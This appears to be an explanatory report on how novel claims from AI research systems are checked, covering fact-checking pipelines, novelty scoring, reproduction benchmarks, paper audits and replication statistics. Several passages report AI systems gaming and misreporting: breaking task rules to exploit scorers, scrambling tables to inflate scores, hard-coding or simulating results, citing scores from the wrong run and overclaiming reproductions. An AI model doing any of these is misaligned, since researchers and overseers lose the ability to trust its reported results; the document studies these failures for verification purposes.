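# Checking AI claims that no existing source contains

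## Why a new claim cannot be looked up

To verify a statement from an AI system, a person or a program usually retrieves a document and checks whether it supports the statement. This method, called lookup-based verification, works well enough for a date, a drug dose or the result of an old experiment. It does not work for a novel claim, which is a statement that no existing document, dataset or record can confirm or refute. AI systems now produce proofs of open theorems, new biological hypotheses, forecasts and findings from fresh experiments, all of which start out as novel claims.

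King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot laboratory for yeast genetics that his group built in the 2000s, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own rounds of hypothesis and experiment. Since then, new claims have become easier to produce. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, points out that a plausible paper used to take expertise and time, which kept many unreliable claims out of the literature. AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing a paper, but checking one takes nearly as much as before.

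Checking a novel claim takes more work than a search. Researchers can rerun the work, test the claim on new data, run a proof through a proof checker, score a forecast after the event, trade on the outcome, ask experts, or have two AI systems debate the claim before a judge.

### The lookup procedure

Automated fact-checkers mostly follow three steps, and the version in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models, is typical. First, a program splits a text into sentences, and a language model extracts atomic claims from them, which are single statements that someone could check separately. A search then fetches pages, splits them into chunks and keeps the five that best match each claim. Finally, a language model decides whether those chunks support the claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, lists two further stages that many systems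 include: matching a claim against claims that fact-checkers have already judged, and writing a justification for the verdict. Neither stage has a stated criterion for correct output.

For novel claims, the decision rule matters most. In *ElementCheck* (2026), a claim counts as supported if the search results support every part of it and contradict none. It counts as refuted if some result contradicts a part of it and no result supports that same part. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough evidence". The rule in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) is stricter about gaps. Partial evidence leaves a claim open, related premises alone are not enough, and the model must never fill gaps from memory. When one document leaves a scientific claim uncertain, the system in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) searches a restricted part of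 the web for more evidence, which helps only if the answer is there.

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow. As King recounts, Swanson joined separate literatures on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's, and no earlier publication had connected fish oil to Raynaud's. A modern checker given his claim that year would have found support for the individual steps but nothing on the overall link, and returned "not enough evidence". It would have given the same verdict to the opposite claim, that fish oil makes Raynaud's worse, because the search would have retrieved the same papers. The checker could not have told a true new claim from a false one, since no document contained the information needed to distinguish them.

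Ordinary misinformation can go unrefuted for the same reason. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) draws on 20,274 claims that the American site PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2021, and discusses the claim that "COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks". No study shows that making the vaccines will spare the sharks, and anyone is unlikely to write one. The fact-checkers rejected the claim by challenging the assumptions behind it. A checker can do the same with a research claim, but that means examining the data, code and reasoning behind it rather than looking it up.

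Some checkers make the problem worse because they have no label for undecided claims. The classifier that *Stick to What You Know* uses to prepare training data has only the labels "supported" and "not supported", so a true discovery gets the same label as a fabrication. The study does use a "not known" label when computing its scores, but it leaves those claims out of the percentages.

### New, traceable and true

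People often confuse whether a claim is new, whether its wording can be traced to an origin, and whether it is true. The provenance of a reported number or sentence is the path back to the run, data or text that produced it.

Novelty is the one question about a new claim that a search can partly answer. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClaimNov, a program that checks the novelty of research proposals. A language model first extracts one to four contributions from a proposal and labels each as a problem, method, resource or result. The program then finds the most similar contributions of the same type in a pool of earlier papers, and a model rates from 1 to 5 how fully each one covers the new contribution. The program converts these ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averages them, halving the weight at each step down the ranking. If three earlier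 papers score 1, 0.5 and 0, coverage is (1 + 0.25) / 1.75, or about 0.71, and novelty is the remaining 0.29. A stronger model then reads the whole profile and decides whether the proposal passes.

To test ClaimNov, the team disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals and put the originals in the pool. ClaimNov caught 367 of the 380. It also rejected only 1.5% of 400 machine-generated ideas that human researchers later carried out, at least in part. Other checks rejected far more of those 400, and one from an existing research system rejected 98.5%. The pools held at most 400 papers, so the experiment tested comparing ideas more than searching a whole literature. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that only 38% reported any novelty check.

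Passing a novelty check is no evidence that a claim is true, since a false statement can also be new. A search can refute a claim to novelty by finding one earlier paper, but it can hardly confirm one. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an audit of four AI research systems. One system had stated that earlier methods for solving physical equations with neural networks never separately tested a particular design choice. The auditors recovered the abstracts of four related works, and none settled the question. An abstract that does not mention a test is weak evidence that nobody ran it, so the claim stayed "unverifiable".

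Traceability fails differently, because it can show where a claim's wording came from without showing whether the claim is true. Another sentence in the audit credited two findings to an earlier system called MACLA. The auditors traced the wording to a summary in the research system's own database, but found no abstract, full text or search result behind it, so they could not tell whether MACLA's developers had reached either finding.

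A system in the same audit claimed that its solution met certain boundary conditions exactly. The mathematics of the construction supports this, but the surviving records do not show that the completed runs used that version of the code. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a missing record as a gap, separate from "drift", which is a confirmed mismatch between a claim and its evidence. When an AI model with web access rechecked all 198 records that the first audit had left unverifiable, it classed 135 as supported and 35 as drifted, and left 28 open.

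### What experts made of 102 statements

The best-known accuracy figures for an AI research system vary widely with the kind of statement. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and an objective and works for up to 12 hours, running analyses and reading papers. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or the code notebook that supports it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos cited.

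The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The published percentages by type imply the following counts:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share | What the experts did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | Analysed the same data themselves |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | Looked for support in published papers |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | Judged whether the inference was reasonable |

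Complete provenance did not prevent errors. In one data-analysis statement, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation in mouse brain tissue. An expert who redid the work found that the system had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and saw no significant correlation. The literature figure has a different weakness, because experts were instructed to mark a claim "refuted" if the literature did not support it, which again confuses unknown claims with false ones.

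Accuracy is lowest, at 57.9%, for interpretations, which neither a source nor a rerun could settle. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos conflates statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and their evaluators also noticed claims that were too strong. They may well be right, but the 57.9% does not measure how many interpretations are true. The experts were told to take the context as correct, run no analysis, and judge only whether the inference was logically reasonable. An inference can pass that test and still be false. An interpretation marked "refuted" may also be true, and one expert ended the explanation for such a verdict by saying that there was not enough information. The sample is only 19 statements, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 77%.

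The figure therefore includes both the system's errors and the limits of the check, and nobody can separate the two using these data. This is a problem because the interpretation is usually the discovery. An independent test in radiation biology examined a separate question, whether Kosmos's ideas hold up against new evidence. Mitchener and colleagues themselves write that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

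### Five kinds of novel claim

It helps to sort novel claims by what could settle them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A new procedure multiplies any two matrices correctly | A proof |
| Computational result | A training method halves a model's error rate on a given test | Running the code on the data again |
| Hypothesis about the physical world | Certain neurons lose a protective protein with age, and immune cells then remove them | New observations or experiments |
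| Forecast | An AI system will pass a named exam before 2029 | The outcome, once the date arrives |
| Judgement of research value or meaning | This result matters more than that one | Nothing mechanical; argument and informed opinion |

One finding often contains several kinds of claim. Kosmos reported that a family of genes becomes less active with age in one region of the mouse brain. The drop in this dataset is a computational result. The claim that the drop exposes a signal which leads immune cells to remove the neurons is a hypothesis about the physical world, and calling the discovery clinically relevant is a value judgement. Checking the numbers does not settle the hypothesis or the value judgement.

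Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers, according to how surely a pass implies truth and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. Proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Citing a source is fourth, expert judgement is sixth, and an AI model's own opinion is last. This order makes sense for statements in general, but a novel claim has no source to cite. If a program or an experiment cannot decide it, only the weaker checks below the fourth tier remain.

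Reproduction means getting the reported result again from the same data and the same analysis. A robustness test analyses the same data in other reasonable ways to see whether the result holds. Replication tests the same claim on new data. By these definitions, the experts who reanalysed Kosmos's data with their own code were running robustness tests, although the paper calls the statements that held up "reproducible". Benchmarks now exist that test AI agents on reproduction as defined here.

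All five kinds of claim appear in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. AI agents now do some of this research. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments with little human direction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AARs work in parallel on one fault in a model. Each reads a survey of earlier methods and a shared leaderboard, picks a method, writes it up, and trains the model once a monitor has approved the code. A separate evaluator then scores the model on held-out data, which the AARs never see. The cycle repeats until progress stops or 48 hours have passed.

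The score is a computational result. The claim that the same method would work on other models is an empirical hypothesis, and like a claim about neurons, it needs new measurements. Whether the method makes a system safer in any sense that matters is partly a matter of judgement, and assessing it can overlap with the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses.

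### Checks as tests with error rates

Any check on novel claims accepts some share of the true ones and, by mistake, some share of the false ones. The share of false claims it accepts is its false pass rate. A strict lookup has a false pass rate near zero for novel claims, but it is useless for checking them because it also accepts almost none of the true ones.

How much we can trust an accepted claim also depends on what share of the claims were true to begin with. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 new claims, of which 100 are true, and a check accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It accepts 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so half of the accepted claims are false even though the check judges 90% of all claims correctly.

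| True claims among 1,000 | True claims passed | False pass rate | Accepted: true | Accepted: false | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | about 10 | 48% |

Catching every true claim barely improves the list, but letting only 1% of false claims pass leaves 90 true claims and 9 false ones. A second check can reduce false passes by a similar amount, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Otherwise, both checks can pass the same false claims.

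The last row of the table is the case that worries Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026). *NOVA* presents a mathematical model of AI systems that generate claims, filter them and learn from those that pass. If *M* is the share of generated claims that are both true and new, *U* the share that are false, *r* the pass rate for true claims and *δ* the false pass rate, then the false share of newly accepted claims is approximately *δU* / (*rM* + *δU*). As a system uses up the easy discoveries, *M* shrinks and the false share rises, even though the check has become no worse. *NOVA* calls this the contamination trap. To keep false claims to a tenth of those accepted, the check in the example needs a false pass rate of about 1.1% when one generated claim in ten is true, and about 0.1% when one in a hundred is.

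Errors that pass can also spread. In the model, when the system accepts a false claim and learns from it, similar false claims become more likely in later rounds. A team of AARs could have the same problem without being retrained. Each AAR reads the shared leaderboard before choosing its next experiment, so a method that reached the top through a flaw in the evaluation would influence what the others try.

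## Rerunning the work and tracing every number

A computational result is usually the easiest kind of novel claim to check, because anyone with the code and data can rerun the experiment. In a careful rerun, the checker first chooses one reported number and decides how close a new number must come to count as a match. They then rebuild the software environment, run the experiment, compare the two numbers, and trace each one to the execution that produced it.

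A checker has to choose which number to compare before rerunning the work, because a paper may report hundreds of numbers and a checker who chooses afterwards can usually find one that agrees. The checker also has to set the tolerance beforehand, and it should depend on how much the result varies from run to run. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) runs each scoring program five times and accepts a difference of up to max(1%, 3*σ*/|*s̄*|), where *s̄* is the average score and *σ* the standard deviation. If scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the tolerance is 1%. If the standard deviation is 2, the tolerance is 6%, so larger errors can pass.

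Tracing deals with a cruder problem, where an AI agent that has read the paper could print the paper's answer without running anything.

### RECLAIM

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, it uses the experiment that needs the least computation while still supporting the central claim, and sets a target number, a tolerance and a limit on hours of use of H100s, a type of processor common in AI research. One paper presents a more efficient way to adapt a model that matches images with text. To reproduce it, an agent has to run the experiment itself and reach 79.42% accuracy, within the tolerance, on a set of satellite images.

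The agent gets the paper, along with links to whatever its authors released. It has to install the software, fix errors and decide how to use its budget. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers into three tiers by what their authors had released.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | Run the released material | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
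| Retrain | Code, but no trained model | Train the model first | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Reimplement | No code | Write the method from the paper | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The other two agents used the models Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Each of the four agents tried every paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the attempts from their logs and saved outputs. It could write scripts to recompute a score, but it never reran an experiment. Copied or hard-coded numbers scored zero. The agents' own reports would have been too unreliable to use instead. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions where Claude Sonnet 5 counted 10, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 where it counted 27.

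Three people also graded the 396 attempts that got started, one person per attempt, without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 score against their judgments of whether each attempt had succeeded was 0.82. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the auditor's confirmations that the humans shared) and recall (the share of the humans' confirmations that the auditor also made). If precision and recall were equal, the humans would have rejected about 13 of the 73 reproductions the auditor confirmed. The humans would have rejected about 323 attempts in all, so the auditor's false pass rate would be about 4%.

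The agents rarely ran out of budget. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their budgeted hours on average, and the 48 attempts at the most expensive papers used 6.2% and produced one success. The most common mistake, in 63 attempts, was to write the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In 38 attempts, the agent measured the wrong released file, such as a different version of the model. Agents ran the paper's main script in 58 of the 73 successes, compared with 160 of the 299 classified failures.

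In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got results outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell how many of these misses the agent caused, because no human reran the papers' experiments on the same machines.

### Stronger agents and easier material

The 41% is not a limit on what AI agents can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. They also note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents rerun released code that is known to work.

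Stronger agents have also done well on social science. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. Part of the gap between these results and RECLAIM's is due to the tasks. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out identical in three manual runs, and few social science analyses require training a large model.

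The ten impossible tasks lacked necessary data or code, so the correct response was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 63.3% (11 false passes in 30 attempts, over three runs of the ten tasks) and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. On the full set of tasks, the paper raised Claude Code's accuracy only from 93.4% to 94.5%. A checker that can manage without the published results should therefore rerun the work before seeing them.

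Ten tasks is a small number, but most benchmarks have none of this kind. Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReplicatorBench* that many benchmarks include only papers that reproduce, so they cannot measure how often an agent would accept one that does not.

Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a much larger exercise on papers of unknown quality. In 19 days, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the machine learning conference ICML 2026. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Participants chose their own papers, as Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* explains, and some tested the claims only at a small scale, so these are not error rates for the whole conference.

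### When the target is a figure

Comparing two numbers takes only arithmetic, but a result may be a curve, and the checker may lack the resources to run the full experiment. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge for such cases. Its benchmark, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, a program blanks out one results figure, and an agent has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate it, often with a smaller experiment. The paper calls this replication, but it is closer to reproduction as defined earlier, because the aim is to recover a published result.

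Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a scoring guide for the task without seeing the original figure, which keeps the guide focused on the scientific claim rather than details such as axis ranges. GPT-5.5 then spends up to ten minutes judging the work, using the original figure, the agent's code and a record of what the agent did, and it can rerun the code. It gives scores from 0 to 1 for resemblance to the figure, support for the paper's claim, fidelity of the experiment, use of computing time and scientific integrity. The final score is the average of the five, so resemblance to the figure counts for only a fifth of it.

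To validate the judge, Falck and colleagues asked 20 people who had a PhD or were working towards one to rank attempts from best to worst, and collected 117 rankings. They also used the judge's scores to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. The judge rated Faraday above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks and 60% of tasks from AI-for-science papers, a field that Faraday's training did not include.

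Human experts agreed that Faraday was stronger on attempts where the judge had given it the advantage. This is useful evidence because a model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. But it covers only those attempts, so it cannot show how often the judge marks down a better attempt.

### Audits of papers written by AI systems

A paper by an AI system may misreport its own experiment even when the experiment went well. Meng and colleagues, who work at Google, developed an audit based on a standard they call Chain-of-Evidence, which requires provenance for every claim. The audit has four parts:

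- **Score verification:** a program reruns the submitted code with the official scorer and compares the result with the paper.
- **Specification violations:** AI judges look for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scorer.
- **References:** a program searches scholarly databases for every item in the bibliography.
- **Method against code:** AI judges compare the paper's description of the method with the program.

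The team audited 15 papers from each of five research systems, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. It verified scores for only 12 papers per system, because one task's score depends on hardware speed.

| System | Score matched | Broke task rules | Phantom references | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
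| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The team designed ScientistOne, their own system, to meet the standard that the audit measures. They also had to adapt the other systems to the tasks. They advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the rest on rule-breaking or on method and code, because its way of searching for solutions fitted the tasks badly.

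The mismatched scores had different causes. In four of AI Scientist-v2's seven cases, the model writing the paper had picked a score from another version of the program. One paper reported 25.39 when the submitted code scored 22.79. The 25.39 was a real output, so searching the logs would have found it, and only tracing it to the right run exposed the error. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing from the submission, so their failed reruns are not evidence that the original scores were wrong.

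The AI judges missed at least one violation. A paper from AI-Researcher raised its score by moving values between the columns of a table, which ruined the table, and the judges caught this. A DeepScientist paper used the same trick, but only two of five judges flagged it, so it passed on a majority vote.

ScientistOne links each number in a paper to a line in the experimental log. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched their log lines to within 5%, and a manual inspection found at most four real mismatches among the other 12. Yet one of ScientistOne's papers described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's public account of the work, gives the same phrase as an example of what competing systems wrote.

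*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, checks papers number by number. A coding agent lists every numerical result and figure label, then looks for contradictions between the paper, the code and the logs. If that doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the code. Each claim is labeled as verified, unverifiable (because the code is missing or the evidence is insufficient), or a fabrication in the data, the experiment or the result. "Fabrication" here means any mismatch between what the paper reports and what the code does or produces, even one caused by an unintentional bug.

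The agent verified 50.0% of 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers, could not verify 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. The sample included papers from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for work with AI as the main author. The agent found at least one fabrication in 59.3% of the accepted papers and 81.5% of the rejected ones. It classed about 12% of the claims in accepted papers as fabricated, compared with about 54% in rejected papers. The difference in quality may be smaller than these rates suggest, because the agent could not verify 68.5% of the claims in accepted papers, compared with 16.5% in rejected ones.

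The 21.2% is probably too low. On a sample of 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that Claude Code reported (98.6%) and 270 of the 337 that Codex reported (80.1%), so Codex was less precise but found more. If both agents divided the papers into similar claims, Claude Code found at most 53% of the fabrications. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because they wanted few false accusations. It still found many problems that AI reviewers, which mostly read the text without the code, had missed.

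A rerun alone would have missed some of them as well. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, supposedly the share of trials in which an agent reached its goal, but the script produced that figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Running it again would give roughly the same number, although no trial had taken place. Hard-coded or simulated values like these accounted for 44.6% of the 1,174 fabricated experiments. Where a reported result did not match the real one, stored logs and files revealed the conflict in 85.9% of cases, and rerunning the code did so in only 10.2%. Anyone who publishes code for others to check should therefore publish the original logs with it.

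### What a failed rerun shows

A failed rerun can mean that the paper is wrong or that the agent is not good enough. How far it should lower our confidence depends on how often the agent succeeds with sound papers. Suppose that 80% of papers are sound, and that an agent reproduces 41% of those and wrongly confirms 4% of the rest. Out of 1,000 papers, it would fail to reproduce 472 sound ones and 192 unsound ones. A failure therefore lowers the chance that a paper is sound only from 80% to 71%, while a success raises it to 98%.

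With an agent that reproduces 93.4% of sound papers, the same failure would reduce the chance to 22%, because a failure by a better agent is stronger evidence against a paper. The 41% may understate how well DeepSeek-V4-Flash does on sound papers, since some of the 34 papers in its tier may have been wrong.

People often fail to reproduce papers too. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, a researcher describes trying to reproduce 255 papers and succeeding with 162 (64%).

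Five independent failures by the weaker agent would lower the chance that the paper is sound to 26%. But agents share weaknesses, and if the released files contain the wrong setting, all five may fail for the same reason. At ICML, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The cause of a failure is usually more informative than the number of failures. A missing software package is hardly evidence against a paper. A faithful rerun that lands well outside the tolerance is much stronger evidence, but only 76 of RECLAIM's 327 unsuccessful attempts ran the right experiment and got a result outside the tolerance.

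A successful rerun, with the number traced to a genuine experiment, is strong evidence that the number is real, but it is little help in judging what the number means. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, DeepScientist's one mismatched paper treated a cost as a score to maximise, so the worst result looked like the best. Similarly, code that scrambles a table to raise its score will produce the same inflated score on every rerun.

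### What outsiders can rerun in alignment research

Much alignment research on small open models is cheap to rerun. RECLAIM's attempts cost an average of $12.21 each, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. If automated alignment researchers train a small open model to behave better, an outside agent can check the reported improvement at a similar cost, provided the researchers' developers release the code, data, trained model and logs. If the trained model or the code is missing, the task falls into one of RECLAIM's harder tiers.

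Work on closed models is much harder to check because outsiders cannot download the model, and its developer can change or withdraw it. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed a paid or closed service, so their success rates do not cover this work. Outsiders also lack the data and machines to check a company's claims about its own training runs and internal use of AI. The nearest substitute for rerunning that work is to let a few independent people inspect the evidence and publish their conclusions.

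METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed recent example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

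Readers cannot repeat most of this work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its figures. A check of how Anthropic divides computing power between capabilities and safety was also planned, but Anthropic dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion.

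Inside access can still change what the public learns. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

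Some outside evaluations are less thorough. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a small number of its own tests over ten business days, but these would probably not reveal an error in one of the 212 scores. Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

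Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has started giving a METR team access similar to that of employees, and that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require certain redactions. Evaluators with internal tools may be able to rerun some of the company's experiments, which readers of a published report cannot do. But a second group would need the same access to repeat the evaluators' work. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

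Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and that they found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production. METR has not verified the patches, and outsiders could not test them without access to that system.

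## Testing a finding on new data, models and conditions

Rerunning an analysis on the same data repeats its mistakes. Suppose a drug trial has 20 patients and, by chance, most of the healthier ones receive the drug. The drug will look effective, and everyone who reruns the analysis will find the same benefit. A trial with new patients is needed to show that the benefit was due to chance.

Replication exposes chance patterns because they are unlikely to recur in new data. In a held-out test, a researcher develops a method on some of the data and an evaluator scores it on data the researcher never saw, so a method that only fits quirks of the development data scores badly. A null model is a deliberately meaningless alternative to the claim, such as a set of genes picked at random. If the random genes predict the outcome just as well, the result gives no reason to single out the original genes.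 Researchers can also test a claim under conditions where a wrong explanation would likely make a wrong prediction.

All of these tests can miss a flaw that the new study shares with the old one. For example, if a questionnaire meant to measure honesty actually measures politeness, it will still measure politeness in every new group of people.

### How often human findings replicate

Research by people provides a baseline. The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, sampled social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018 and checked them in three ways.

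| Check | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Repeated the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers | 53.6% of papers matched precisely, 73.5% at least approximately |
| Robustness test | Had at least five analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 studies | 34% of reanalyses gave the same result, 74% the same conclusion |
| Replication | Tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data | 49.3% of papers and 55.1% of claims replicated |

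In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) ran their replications on either newly collected data or existing data that the original study had not used. They counted a claim as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern. The 49.3% replication rate counts each paper once, however many of its claims they tested. In another 40.4% of papers, the new study found no significant effect, and in 9.7% it found a significant effect with an opposing pattern.

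The effects were also smaller in the replications, with the median correlation falling from *r* = 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, so the typical share fell from about 6% to 1%.

Selection explains part of this. Tyner and colleagues replicated only positive results, and journals mostly publish positive results. In a sample of 200 papers, 89.6% of the 3,066 results were significant. A study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to reach significance than one that underestimates it, so published effects are too large on average, even if every researcher has behaved well.

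A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was false. The median replication had a sample of 545 and would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one first reported. But if the true correlation were only 0.10, a study of that size would detect it about two times in three. The replication rate also depends on how success is measured. Across the 13 measures Tyner and colleagues tried, it ranged from 28.6%, when the original effect had to fall within the new study's confidence interval, to 74.8%, when they pooled the old and new results.

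Whether a result could be reproduced from its original data and code was a poor guide to whether it would replicate on new data. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, the correlations between the three checks were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Economics had nearly the highest reproduction rate, at 70%, but the lowest replication rate, at 43%. Education had the lowest reproduction rate, at 25%, but the highest replication rate, at 63%, though only 13 education papers went through replication.

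Even reproduction was often impossible, because only 24% of 600 papers had data available (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), results were precisely reproduced for 77% of papers whose authors had shared both data and code, compared with 11% of papers for which the checkers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

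### Fixing the analysis in advance

An analyst's choice of method can change a study's result. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), independent analysts used the same data to answer the same question as the original study. In 24% of the reanalyses, they found no effect or an inconclusive one where the original study had reported a finding, and in another 2% they found the opposite effect. A researcher who tries several reasonable analyses and reports only the most impressive one can therefore produce a positive result from weak evidence.

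If there is no real effect, a single analysis still has a 5% chance of reaching the usual threshold for significance. The chance that at least one analysis reaches it is 23% with five independent analyses and more than 99% with 100, which an AI agent can easily run in an afternoon. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real figures are lower.

Preregistration limits this freedom. Before seeing the data, researchers deposit a dated plan that states the hypothesis, the analysis and often what will count as success. Readers can then compare the plan with the published paper. The SCORE replication teams preregistered their studies, and other researchers reviewed the plans in advance.

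The argument for preregistration is stronger than the direct evidence that it raises replication rates. The Center for Open Science published a post about a study of reforms meant to raise those rates, including preregistration, but the study has since been retracted. Preregistration also doesn't fix a bad measure or a biased sample, since a researcher can plan a flawed study in advance and carry it out faithfully.

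### Kosmos against random genes

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three of Kosmos's hypotheses in radiation biology, one of which named two genes. For each hypothesis, they calculated how well the genes Kosmos named predicted the outcome. They then did the same for thousands of random genes, or random sets of the same size, and counted how many predicted it at least as well.

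| What Kosmos proposed | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells activate the protective protein p53 | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
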